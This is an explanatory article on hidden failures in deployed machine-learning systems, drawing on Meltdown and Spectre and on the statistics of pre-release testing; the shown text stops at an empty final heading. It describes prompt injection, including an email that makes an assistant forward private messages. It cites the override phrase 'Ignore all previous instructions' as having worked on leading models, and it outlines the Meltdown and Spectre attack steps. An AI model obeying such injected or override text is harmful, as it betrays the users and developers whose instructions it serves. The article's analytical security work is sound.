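# Unanticipated failures of deployed machine-learning systems and the late discovery of vulnerabilities

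## What an unanticipated failure is and how it stays hidden

In machine learning, a computer learns to do a task from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to read handwriting, hospitals use it to flag patients at risk, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built with it. An unanticipated failure is a failure of such a system that its designers had neither listed nor tested for when they released it. Some of these failures are found within days, but others stay hidden for years while more and more people come to depend on the system. That is why people compare them with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that went unnoticed for about two decades.

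### Rules that people can read and behavior that comes from data

To make a cash machine refuse withdrawals above the balance, a programmer writes a line of code that compares the two amounts. Anyone with the code can read that line and see what the machine will do, whatever the balance.

A learned system has no such line. Its developers collect data, set up a network of adjustable connections, and run a training procedure that changes the strengths of those connections (the "weights") whenever the model makes a mistake. The model's behavior comes from this process rather than from instructions someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how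 useful or risky it will be in the world.

Developers check a learned system mainly by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with ordinary computer security. It observes that common security bugs tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as failing to clean a program's input. AI models succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. When a failure appears only in rare situations, testers often have no obvious place to start looking.

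Plenty of ordinary software also reaches its users without readable code, and flaws in readable code can go unnoticed for a very long time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an effort to find vulnerabilities in important software with an AI model, provides two examples. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. The other had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed the flaws. Readable code still gives people something to search and, when they find a flaw, a particular line to change. Someone who finds a bad behavior in a learned model often has neither an explanation of it nor a line to rewrite.

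### Failures, flaws and incidents

Suppose a bank uses a learned system to read handwritten payment slips, and the system misreads sevens with a bar through the stem as fours. Each misread slip is a failure. In the standard vocabulary of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A failure mode is the form the departure takes, here the confusion of barred sevens with fours. The flaw is whatever in the trained model produces the confusion. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a "fault", and they call a fault dormant until it causes an error. The bank's flaw is dormant as long as nobody writes a barred seven.

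Their definition also covers a system that does exactly what its specification requires, if the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. This matters a good deal for machine learning because designers of learned systems seldom start with a complete specification. They have examples and a score to maximize, and the gap between those and what they want is one source of unanticipated failures.

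*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. In the bank's case, an incident occurs when a shop receives 400 dollars instead of 700. The meaning of "vulnerability" is less settled. *FLARE-AI* defines it almost exactly as it defines "hazard", and the difference is mostly that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard". In the narrower sense, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can deliberately use to make a system do harm or leak information. The misread seven is a vulnerability in this sense if a customer could write barred sevens on purpose to pay less.

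Microsoft and Harvard researchers used this difference between accident and intent to organize a catalog of failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of intentional failure, in which an adversary sets out to subvert the system, and six kinds of unintentional failure. One example of an intentional failure involves sunglasses with a printed design that stops a face-recognition system from recognizing the wearer. In an example of an unintentional failure, two software agents learned to cross a simulated space without touching lava, but they no longer avoided the lava after researchers moved it slightly.

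The lava case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model can pass all of its developers' tests and still perform badly when the cameras, customers or season change.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also noted that seven of the eleven kinds of attack do not break the usual technical rules of access. The attacker sends the system pictures, text or questions as any customer might, without stealing a password or entering a forbidden part of the system. A security team that watches for break-ins could miss such an attack.

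The 2019 list predates prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material an AI assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant treats that text as an instruction. An attacker may only need to send a company's assistant an email containing the right sentence to make it forward private messages.

The catalog defines an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That fits a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box. It fits poorly with another entry on the list, image-recognition systems that do much worse when a picture contains fog or noise, because those outputs are incorrect. The catalog's split by intent is more useful than its definition, as long as readers remember that it sorts causes of failure rather than flaws, since a single flaw, like the bank's, can lead to both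 accidents and fraud.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw found after release passes through five steps: introduction, latency, discovery, disclosure and repair. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) presents an early model of this kind for computer security. In that model, a flaw's life begins only when the product can reach users, so a mistake the developer catches in the laboratory does not count.

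Flaws can enter a system over a period of years. Avižienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a form of development, so every update can add a flaw. Reuse can also reintroduce an old one. Because training a large model is expensive, many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained, and each product they build can contain the original flaw. Open-weight models are especially easy to reuse because anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set by training). The maker of such a model cannot recall or update the copies.

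The latent period, the time between release and discovery, lasts longer when the inputs that trigger the flaw are rare, and also when the failure does not look like one. A crash gets attention, whereas a wrong answer in fluent prose may not. For programmed software there are measurements. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that a vulnerability in open-source software survives about four years on average, with about two years for the browser project Chromium and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that arises when a flaw has the same chance of removal each year, however long it has already lasted. If the mean is four years, the share of flaws that outlive *t* years is

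e^(−*t*/4)

which gives about 8 percent after ten years and under 1 percent after twenty. These numbers should be read with some care. They run to the repair of the flaw and not to its discovery, and they cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed. A flaw that is still latent today is in nobody's average.

Limited testing also keeps failures hidden for longer. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

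As Arbaugh and colleagues point out, the date a flaw was first discovered is often unknowable because whoever found it may never tell anyone. A flaw's official latent period may therefore include months or years in which an attacker knew about it. Failures of learned systems are also hard to recognize, because a user who gets one odd answer cannot easily tell a stray error from a failure mode. Somebody has to collect many odd answers and notice what they have in common.

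Someone who discovers a flaw then has to report it to the right people. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The organizations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Each of these obstacles lengthens the time between someone discovering a flaw and the people who could act on it finding out.

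Finally, repair can continue long after a fix exists. Arbaugh and colleagues traced break-ins through phf, a small program that came with two common packages of web-server software. A researcher disclosed a flaw in it in February 1996, and advisories explaining the correction followed within weeks. Break-ins rose sharply only in August, and they continued until November 1998. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore distinguishes between when a fix is ready and when it is in place. A company that runs the software on its own machines, as with most chatbots, can install a fix as soon as it is ready, but customers who run their own copies must first hear of the fix and then install it.

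All of that assumes a fix exists, but for many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models, Sinha and colleagues find only mitigations, which make a flaw rarer, harder to use or less harmful without removing it as a patch would. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone deliberately alters or chooses to make a model err, and researchers have studied them for more than a decade with little progress on image classifiers. Prompt injection became less successful during 2025, but in tests cited in the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Open-weight models are the hardest case because several mitigations depend on the developer controlling access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that once the weights are public, developers cannot apply some measures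 everywhere, including monitoring and banning abusive users.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

A failure can be unanticipated in different senses. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of rare disaster: those unknown to everyone, those unknown to the people assessing the risk but known to others, and those the assessors knew of but judged too improbable to expect. The same division works for machine-learning failures, even when the harm is modest.

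In the first sense, nobody had thought of the failure. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association guide to which Aven contributed, describes an industrial case. Until about 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to support them, but those experiments had used too little gas. Judging a system by trying inputs can create the same false confidence if the tests are on the wrong scale.

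A failure is unanticipated in the second sense when researchers knew of it but the product's makers did not test for it. Published research had described the effect of fog on image recognition by 2019, so a company that released a camera system in 2021 without testing it in fog could not reasonably call a failure in fog unforeseeable. In the third sense, the makers knew of the failure but judged it too rare to matter, so they did not plan to test for it or guard against it.

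Which sense applies depends on whose knowledge is considered. For example, an app that checks photographs of tomato leaves for disease might call sick leaves healthy under the purple lamps of an indoor farm. If the app's designer had considered colored light but dismissed it because nearly all customers grew their tomatoes outdoors, the failure fits the third sense for the designer. A researcher who had published on colored light and plant images would put it in the second, as a known problem that the product's tests left out. For a grower who loses a crop and had never imagined that a lamp could matter, it is effectively the first. The date matters too, because the designer's estimate may have been sound at release and become wrong only as indoor farming spread.

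Aven separates the three senses because they call for different measures. Developers can do little before release about failures in the first sense, so the work shifts to noticing trouble early and limiting the damage. Outside testers and a decent reading of the literature can catch failures in the second sense. Failures in the third sense require someone to go back to the old estimate and check whether its assumptions still hold.

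The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association adds that an accident can surprise everyone on one installation but not the industry as a whole, for which a realistic analysis may predict a major accident somewhere within ten years. Similarly, the developer of a machine-learning system cannot name the failure mode that the tests have missed, but can reasonably expect that there is one.

Different kinds of evidence are suited to finding out how often released systems have flaws of this kind, how long the flaws stay hidden, how much harm they do, and how far they can be repaired. An experiment can prove that a flaw exists and that a proposed repair fails, but may reveal little about how often a hospital would run into the flaw. Incident records cover real harm, but only harm that somebody noticed, understood and chose to report.

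## The hardware precedent of Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. They let a program work out data it isn't allowed to read, such as another program's passwords. When researchers published them in January 2018, nearly every computer in use had at least one of them. They are a useful first case because researchers know in unusual detail how they work, who found them and what drawbacks the repairs had.

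### How a processor runs ahead

Fetching a number from main memory typically takes a processor more than 100 clock cycles, according to Jann Horn (2018) of Google's security team Project Zero. A processor that waited for every fetch would be idle much of the time.

Designers reduce the waiting with a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. If a program reads the same number twice, the second read usually comes from the cache and is much quicker. The program gets the same number either way, but it can detect whether the number was in the cache by timing the read.

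Designers also let the processor work during the wait. In out-of-order execution, which goes back to a 1967 algorithm, the processor carries out later instructions while an earlier one is still waiting for its data. In speculative execution, it carries on before it knows which instructions come next. Suppose a program pays out money only if the balance covers the withdrawal, and the balance has not yet arrived from memory. The processor predicts the result from how such checks turned out before, saves its current state and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, it discards the results and returns to the saved state; otherwise, it has saved time. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Spectre, notes that processors routinely run nearly 200 instructions ahead in this way.

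The processor restores whatever a program can read directly, but data it fetched along the wrong path stays in the cache. Designers assumed this was harmless because a leftover copy changes only how long a later read takes, not what the read returns. Both attacks recover secrets from those copies.

### How Meltdown works

The core of an operating system, the kernel, has memory that ordinary programs may not read. In 2017 the major operating systems nevertheless included this memory in every program's address space, marked as inaccessible, because this made switching between program and kernel fast. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of the address space included all of the computer's physical memory, so anyone who could read that part could read everything in the computer's memory.

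Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed how to get around the marker. The attack recovers one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time:

1. The attacker's program asks for a byte of kernel memory, which it may not have.
2. The processor fetches the byte before the permission check takes effect, and runs the next instructions as well. These use the secret byte to choose one of 256 pages in the program's own memory. If the byte is 84, the processor reads page 84.
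3. The check fails. The processor discards the byte, and the program never sees it, but page 84 is still in the cache.
4. The program reads all 256 of its own pages and times each read. Page 84 comes back fastest, so the secret byte was 84.

On one Intel processor, Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02 percent of the bytes wrong. At that speed, copying all 8 gigabytes of a computer's memory would take about four and a half hours. They recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. They also read data across the boundary between two customers that a hosting service ran on the same kernel.

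Lipp and colleagues' Meltdown attack succeeded on Intel processors but failed on the AMD and ARM chips they tried. A simpler demonstration showed that those chips also ran instructions that came after a forbidden read, so the researchers left open whether a faster version of the attack would work there. Communications of the ACM later listed some ARM designs as vulnerable, but apparently no AMD processors.

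### How Spectre works

In Spectre, the attacker gets a victim program to run ahead along a wrong path and read memory that the program is allowed to read, so the attack does not need a late permission check.

A carefully written program might hold a list of 16 items and check that a requested number is within the list before returning the item. An attacker first sends several valid requests, which train the processor's predictor to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then pushes the length of the list out of the cache, which makes the next check slow, and asks for item 5,000. While waiting for the length, the processor acts on the prediction and reads whatever is stored 5,000 places along, perhaps part of an encryption key. It uses that value in a second lookup, which leaves a trace in the cache. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the results. The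 attacker then recovers the value by timing reads, as in Meltdown.

The victim's code is correct, including its check. A reviewer who read every line would find no path on which the program returns item 5,000.

A second variant uses jumps whose destinations a program looks up in memory. The processor predicts these destinations too, and an attacker can train the predictor from a separate program so that the victim briefly runs a fragment of code the attacker chose. Horn used this method to read a host computer's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second from inside a virtual machine, the kind of isolated system that cloud companies rent out. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version of Spectre in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

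Spectre is slower than Meltdown, and the attacker has to adapt it to each victim, but it works on many more chips. Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on processors from Intel and AMD and on the ARM-based chips in popular phones, and they estimated that billions of devices have such processors.

### From early warnings to early publication

Much of the information behind Meltdown and Spectre had been public for years. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. Intel's manuals, which Horn quotes, stated that its processors could load data speculatively and could cache data that a program had never accessed in normal operation. But nobody had published a way for an attacker to exploit this behavior.

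In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Anders Fogh (2018), a malware researcher who studied processors in the evenings, describes the research that led up to the discovery of Meltdown. Work on cache timing around 2005 laid the foundation. In 2013, researchers showed that an attempt to read kernel memory revealed the layout of that memory, though not its contents. By the end of 2016, researchers had also shown that branch prediction leaked information. Fogh compares the work to mapping unknown territory, where Meltdown was a single blind spot surrounded by published research.

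Most of the people closest to the discovery of Meltdown and Spectre did not believe the flaws existed. According to the Taipei Times (2018), Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology told Fogh in 2016 that chipmakers would have found such a hole in testing and would never have sold the chips. Fogh pitched the idea to the Graz team again in March 2017, and on July 28 he published his own failed attempt. He did not know that Horn had found both flaws in April and reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1.

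The companies prepared their response in private, but part of it required changes to Linux, which developers discuss publicly. The Graz team had written one such change, KAISER, to stop the leak of the kernel's layout, and it happened to block Meltdown as well. The team could see engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft putting a surprising amount of work into KAISER, sometimes without saying why. In *Notes from the Intelpocalypse*, Jonathan Corbet (2018) recalls that rumors of a secret processor flaw circulated from November 2017 onward. Late that month, Thomas Prescher of the German firm Cyberus Technology got Meltdown to work after an evening discussing Fogh's post with friends. The Graz team got it to work on December 3. Both groups told Intel, which replied on December 13 that others had already reported the problem.

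These near-simultaneous discoveries were only partly independent, although people often cite them as a striking coincidence. Horn had no such lead, but Prescher started from Fogh's failed attempt, and the Graz team started from the visible signs of a secret repair, so the repair effort itself helped others find the flaw. The sequence fits Fogh's account, in which researchers who follow the same literature make the same discoveries.

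The companies had planned a joint announcement for the second week of January. But the technology site The Register published a story on January 2, before all the patches were ready, and Intel confirmed the problem the next day. Seven months had passed since Horn's report, although people who find a flaw customarily give the manufacturer about 90 days before disclosing it.

### Repairs and later variants

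KAISER removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address map, so instructions that the processor runs ahead of time can't fetch it. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that this stopped the leak, except from a few small regions that the processor's design requires to stay in the map. KAISER is a mitigation because it leaves the flaw in the chip, though nearly everyone called it a patch. Intel later changed the hardware, and its newer processors don't have the original Meltdown flaw.

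The slowdown from the patches depended on the computer's workload. Intel and other companies reported little or no effect in most tests and slowdowns of up to 30 percent for unusual workloads. Gruss told the Taipei Times that a patch had made certain operations take about 400 percent longer in one of Amazon's tests, and that Amazon still wanted every Linux user to install it.

Spectre was harder to deal with than Meltdown. Turning off speculation would stop it but make processors much slower. Programmers can insert instructions that make the processor wait at a risky check, but Kocher and colleagues warned that doing this at every check would slow programs severely, while doing it only in security-critical code would leave the rest of the program open to attack. They called all such measures stop-gaps and argued that a lasting solution required changing the instruction set architecture, the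 specification shared by chip designers and programmers, to specify what a processor may and may not reveal.

New variants have appeared ever since. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) that researchers had demonstrated seven more attacks by November 2018. Each repair can take a lot of work. Daniel Moghimi discovered a later Intel flaw called Downfall. In an essay for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, he recalls that hundreds of people across the industry worked on the response, including chip engineers, kernel developers and lawyers.

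In May 2025, SecurityWeek reported on Training Solo, a group of attacks in which the victim's own code trains the branch predictor. This undermined defenses that isolate one program's training from another's. Intel issued updates that month for a separate flaw in its branch prediction. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an attack called Interrupt Injection. Modern systems clean the branch predictor before the kernel uses it. The attacker times a hardware interrupt (a signal that makes the processor pause and handle something else) to arrive just after the cleaning, corrupting the predictor again, according to The Hacker News' *CPU Security*. The attack works from an ordinary user account with all current defenses against the second Spectre variant switched on, and it read kernel memory with about 92 percent accuracy, according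 to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026). Intel and AMD confirmed the behavior.

Privacy Guides adds that engineers had widely assumed that interrupts were harmless. Yet Kocher and colleagues had written in 2018 that nobody knew how speculative execution behaved around interrupt handling, and the topic was on a public list of open questions for eight years.

The same month, Intel (2026) released updates for another leak in this family, and a different group showed that several processors based on RISC-V, a newer and simpler instruction set, were also vulnerable to Spectre. In September, researchers used leftover predictions from deleted code to recover the administrator's password hash on Linux machines within minutes. Manufacturers usually respond to each report with a targeted mitigation or argue that it contains nothing new. When a researcher found a way to chain fragments of code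 into a Spectre attack, AMD described the work in *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* as an extension of known issues and said that existing guidance still applied. AMD may well be right, but a class of flaw covered by existing guidance still exists, and other researchers can extend it.

### Why it took twenty years

In *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors* (2018), Schneier attributes the late discovery of these flaws mostly to a lack of attention. He writes that chip designers were in a hurry to make computers faster and lacked the expertise to find such flaws, while the people who had the expertise were busy with ordinary software. He expected researchers to find many more once they began to look, and they did in the following years.

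Inattention only partly explains the late discovery, because chipmakers did test their products extensively. They tested them against the instruction set architecture, which defines what each instruction must do to the data a program can see but does not specify timing. A processor that leaked a password through its cache still did what the architecture required, so it passed. Moghimi makes a similar point about later flaws, in which individual parts of Intel's chips looked fine to a validation engineer and leaked data only in combination with other parts and with real software. More testing of the same kind would not have found Meltdown, because someone first had to notice that the standard of correctness was incomplete.

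Gruss's remark in 2016 points to another cause. He was one of the few people able to find the flaw, but he put the idea aside because he assumed the manufacturer must already have checked. The manufacturer had no outside reports of trouble, so each side could take the other's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The figure of twenty years is an inference from processor design. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, lists effectively every Intel processor since 1995, apart from two product lines, as potentially affected by Meltdown, because they all execute instructions out of order. The oldest designs on which Lipp and colleagues reported a successful attack date from 2010, so the vulnerability demonstrably went undiscovered for about seven years, and probably for twenty-two.

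Either would be long for software. By the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for open-source programs, fewer than 1 in 100 vulnerabilities would survive for twenty years. With their seven-year average for OpenSSL, the share rises to

e^(−20/7) ≈ 0.057

or nearly 6 percent. A twenty-year flaw is therefore rare but not freakish, as the even older one in OpenBSD also suggests. The comparison is generous to the hardware, because the software lifetimes run to repair, and by that measure Spectre's has not ended.

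Flaws probably stay latent longer in chips than in programs. Programmers can remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite code, but chip designers kept speculative execution from one generation to the next and extended it, because it did much to make each new processor faster.

### How far the comparison with learned systems holds

In 2016, Gruss reasoned that such a serious flaw in such a widely used product would already have been found, because so many experts had tested it. The argument was sensible, but Meltdown and Spectre showed that it was wrong. Anyone who now makes the same argument about a popular AI model has to explain why it should work better there. But people remember Meltdown and Spectre because they were extreme, and this single case can't be used to estimate how many AI models contain a comparable flaw. How well it applies to learned systems depends on how closely the causes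 match.

Prompt injection closely resembles the processor flaw in some respects. The processor flaw comes from a feature that makes the product valuable, and prompt injection does similarly. People like AI assistants because they can give them instructions in ordinary language. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to this same ability, since any text the model takes in can also act as a command. Removing that ability would take away much of the product's value, just as switching off speculation would make a processor much slower.

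Spectre also works on chips from competing manufacturers, because they all adopted the same technique. Williams-King and colleagues point to attacks on language models that likewise succeed across many designs.

Sinha and colleagues compare the unpatchable weaknesses of AI to Spectre. They recommend that security teams treat these weaknesses as classes and record each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within its class. Chipmakers have ended up working this way with Spectre, as each new attack has received its own identification number. A team that counts only the individual vulnerabilities can report steady progress even though the underlying weakness remains.

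In a 2026 essay for SIGARCH, Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, extends the comparison to AI agents, which carry out tasks by reading files, running programs and using the internet. An agent acts on its interpretation of a request before the user has confirmed it, much as a processor acts on a predicted branch. If the user corrects the agent, it tries again, but the first attempt may have had effects that can't be undone. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request to tidy a folder might send a summary of the files to an outside service, and the user could not recall the summary even after restoring the folder. An agent's wrong path can also last for minutes and extend over several companies' computers, while a processor's lasts nanoseconds.

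Sethumadhavan's essay is a forecast and does not document attacks that exploited such leftovers. His account of incentives is better supported, because it describes what has already happened with Spectre. He argues that good technical solutions exist, but that they make chips slower or more complicated and need several companies to act together, so each company can say that the problem belongs to another. An agent depends on a model provider, an operator, an operating system and a chipmaker, and each can make the same excuse.

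The comparison is weaker for specifications. The instruction set architecture left out timing, but it did define precisely what a processor must undo after a wrong prediction, and engineers can amend it. Sethumadhavan notes that agents have no equivalent. The outlook for learned systems is therefore worse, because their developers would first have to write down what correct behavior is. This also makes a repair as clean as the hardware change that ended Meltdown in newer chips unlikely.

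Some AI systems are easier to replace than chips. A processor stays in its machine for years, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. Fast replacement is not an option for open-weight models. Where it is possible, it ought to shorten latent periods, provided the new model doesn't have the same weakness as the old one. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the standing instructions that developers had given to OpenAI's leading models. The phrase was publicly known, and the company could have changed its models at any point in that time.

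The general weakness behind Spectre went unrecognized for about two decades, whereas researchers identified the best-known weaknesses of AI models early, including adversarial examples. AI models today are more like processors after January 2018 than before it, because the class of weakness is public, no general fix exists and new variants keep appearing. The AI equivalent of Spectre before its discovery would be a kind of failure that nobody has yet thought of. The precedent makes it unwise to rule out such a failure, but it is not evidence that one exists.

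When the discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre were asked in 2018 whether anyone had used the flaws in a real attack, they answered, "We don't know." Sethumadhavan notes that manufacturers can still say they have seen no large-scale attacks. Small attacks would be hard to detect because the attacker only reads memory, but a mass theft of passwords would probably have been noticed in other ways. On present evidence, most of the known cost of these flaws came from defending against them.

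Defenders of chips have had time to respond partly because a Spectre attack is hard to carry out. The attacker generally has to run code on the victim's machine and understand the processor in detail. This offers little reassurance about AI, because an attack on a language model can consist of a sentence, and Williams-King and colleagues mention bloggers who keep lists of attacks that work.

The comparison also leaves out accidental failures. Meltdown exposed passwords only when someone wrote a program to extract them, and a computer that nobody attacked worked normally. Learned systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, as with the bank's misread sevens. Processors offer little guidance on such failures. Statistics and the study of how models learn provide more relevant evidence.

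Williams-King and colleagues offer a more hopeful precedent from ordinary software. For decades, defenders had little success protecting C and C++ programs against attacks that corrupt memory, because attackers responded to each defense with a new attack. Programmers can now avoid most such flaws by using a language such as Rust, which rules them out by design. Sinha and colleagues believe that AI developers still have a chance to make a similar change, because the industry has not yet committed to insecure designs the way the internet has committed to an insecure system for routing traffic. That chance shrinks as more companies build products on current models.

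## Statistics: what testing before release can and cannot rule out

Chipmakers' tests missed Meltdown because they checked against an incomplete standard. Testing can also miss a serious flaw when every test checks the right thing, because developers can try only a sample of the inputs a system will receive, and that sample may include none of the inputs that trigger a rare failure.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

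Suppose an AI assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 10 million, and its developer tries 100,000 requests before release. Suppose also, generously, that the test requests resemble the ones customers will send, that the tests are independent of each other, and that the developer recognizes the dangerous answer whenever it appears.

If a single request fails with probability *p*, it passes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

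1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 10 million and *n* at 100,000, the chance that testing reveals the failure is just under 1 percent. If customers then send a billion requests a day, the failure occurs about 100 times a day. Language models do receive billions of queries every day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

Developers usually face the problem from the other side. They have run *n* tests without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The convention is to find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The answer is therefore

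*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean tests, which is as many requests as customers send in about 43 minutes at that volume.

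The bound applies to the combined rate of all failures that the developer would recognize, and a single failure mode can be far rarer than that. For example, a model with 1,000 failure modes, each of which occurs in 1 request in 10 million, would fail about ten times in 100,000 tests. Those ten failures would probably all come from different modes, and fixing all ten modes would lower the failure rate by only 1 percent.

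It is tempting to read the bound as a 95 percent probability that the true rate is lower, but it only says how surprising a clean run would be if the rate were higher. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, preferred to calculate a probability directly. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of the tests. For an observer who starts with no opinion at all, a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t* with probability

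*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

The program therefore has even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The same reasoning applies to requests instead of hours. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the odds are even that the first failure will come within the next 100,000 requests. A system that handles a billion requests a day receives that many in about the first nine seconds after release.

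An observer who already believes the program is reliable will estimate a higher reliability after testing, but most of the confidence in that estimate comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

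Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a system has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would need to test software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One test computer would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before the first failure, and 10,000 computers running at once would take about 114 years.

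The two NASA researchers also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the decline in the failure rate. In one of six programs from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but the last bug to be repaired would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

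Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves a program more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In the testing of one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much running time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see such a fault, but if a million customers ran the program around the clock, it would cause about 200 errors a year among them.

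Repairing a fault can introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterward. AI developers adjust their models often, and the absence of failures in one version is weak evidence that the next will be reliable.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test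 fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles could support a claim about injury or crash rates, which are much higher than the death rate. Road testing therefore suits frequent, less serious failures, though companies have still had to recall robotaxi software after problems on public roads.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND paper mentions neither of the 1993 papers. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because researchers have since explored many limits of such calculations. His criticism is about other things that could undermine a claim that the cars are safe, and it gives no reason to think that fewer miles would be enough.

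A system can be much more reliable than anyone can demonstrate in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from the switches' record in service. For new software, they recommend other grounds for confidence, such as simple designs and small changes to trusted products. They warn that these help less than in mechanical engineering, because a program can handle one input correctly and fail on the next, while a bridge that holds 50 tons will also hold 40. Nobody has shown that learned models are better in this respect.

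Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run tests quickly and on many computers at once. A large company could afford 30 million queries, but it would then have to judge 30 million answers. Butler and Finelli noted that someone must decide whether each output is correct, and that this can take longer than producing it. AI companies often use a second model to judge the answers. If that model wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 10,000, about three real failures would be hidden among 3,000 false alarms.

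### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

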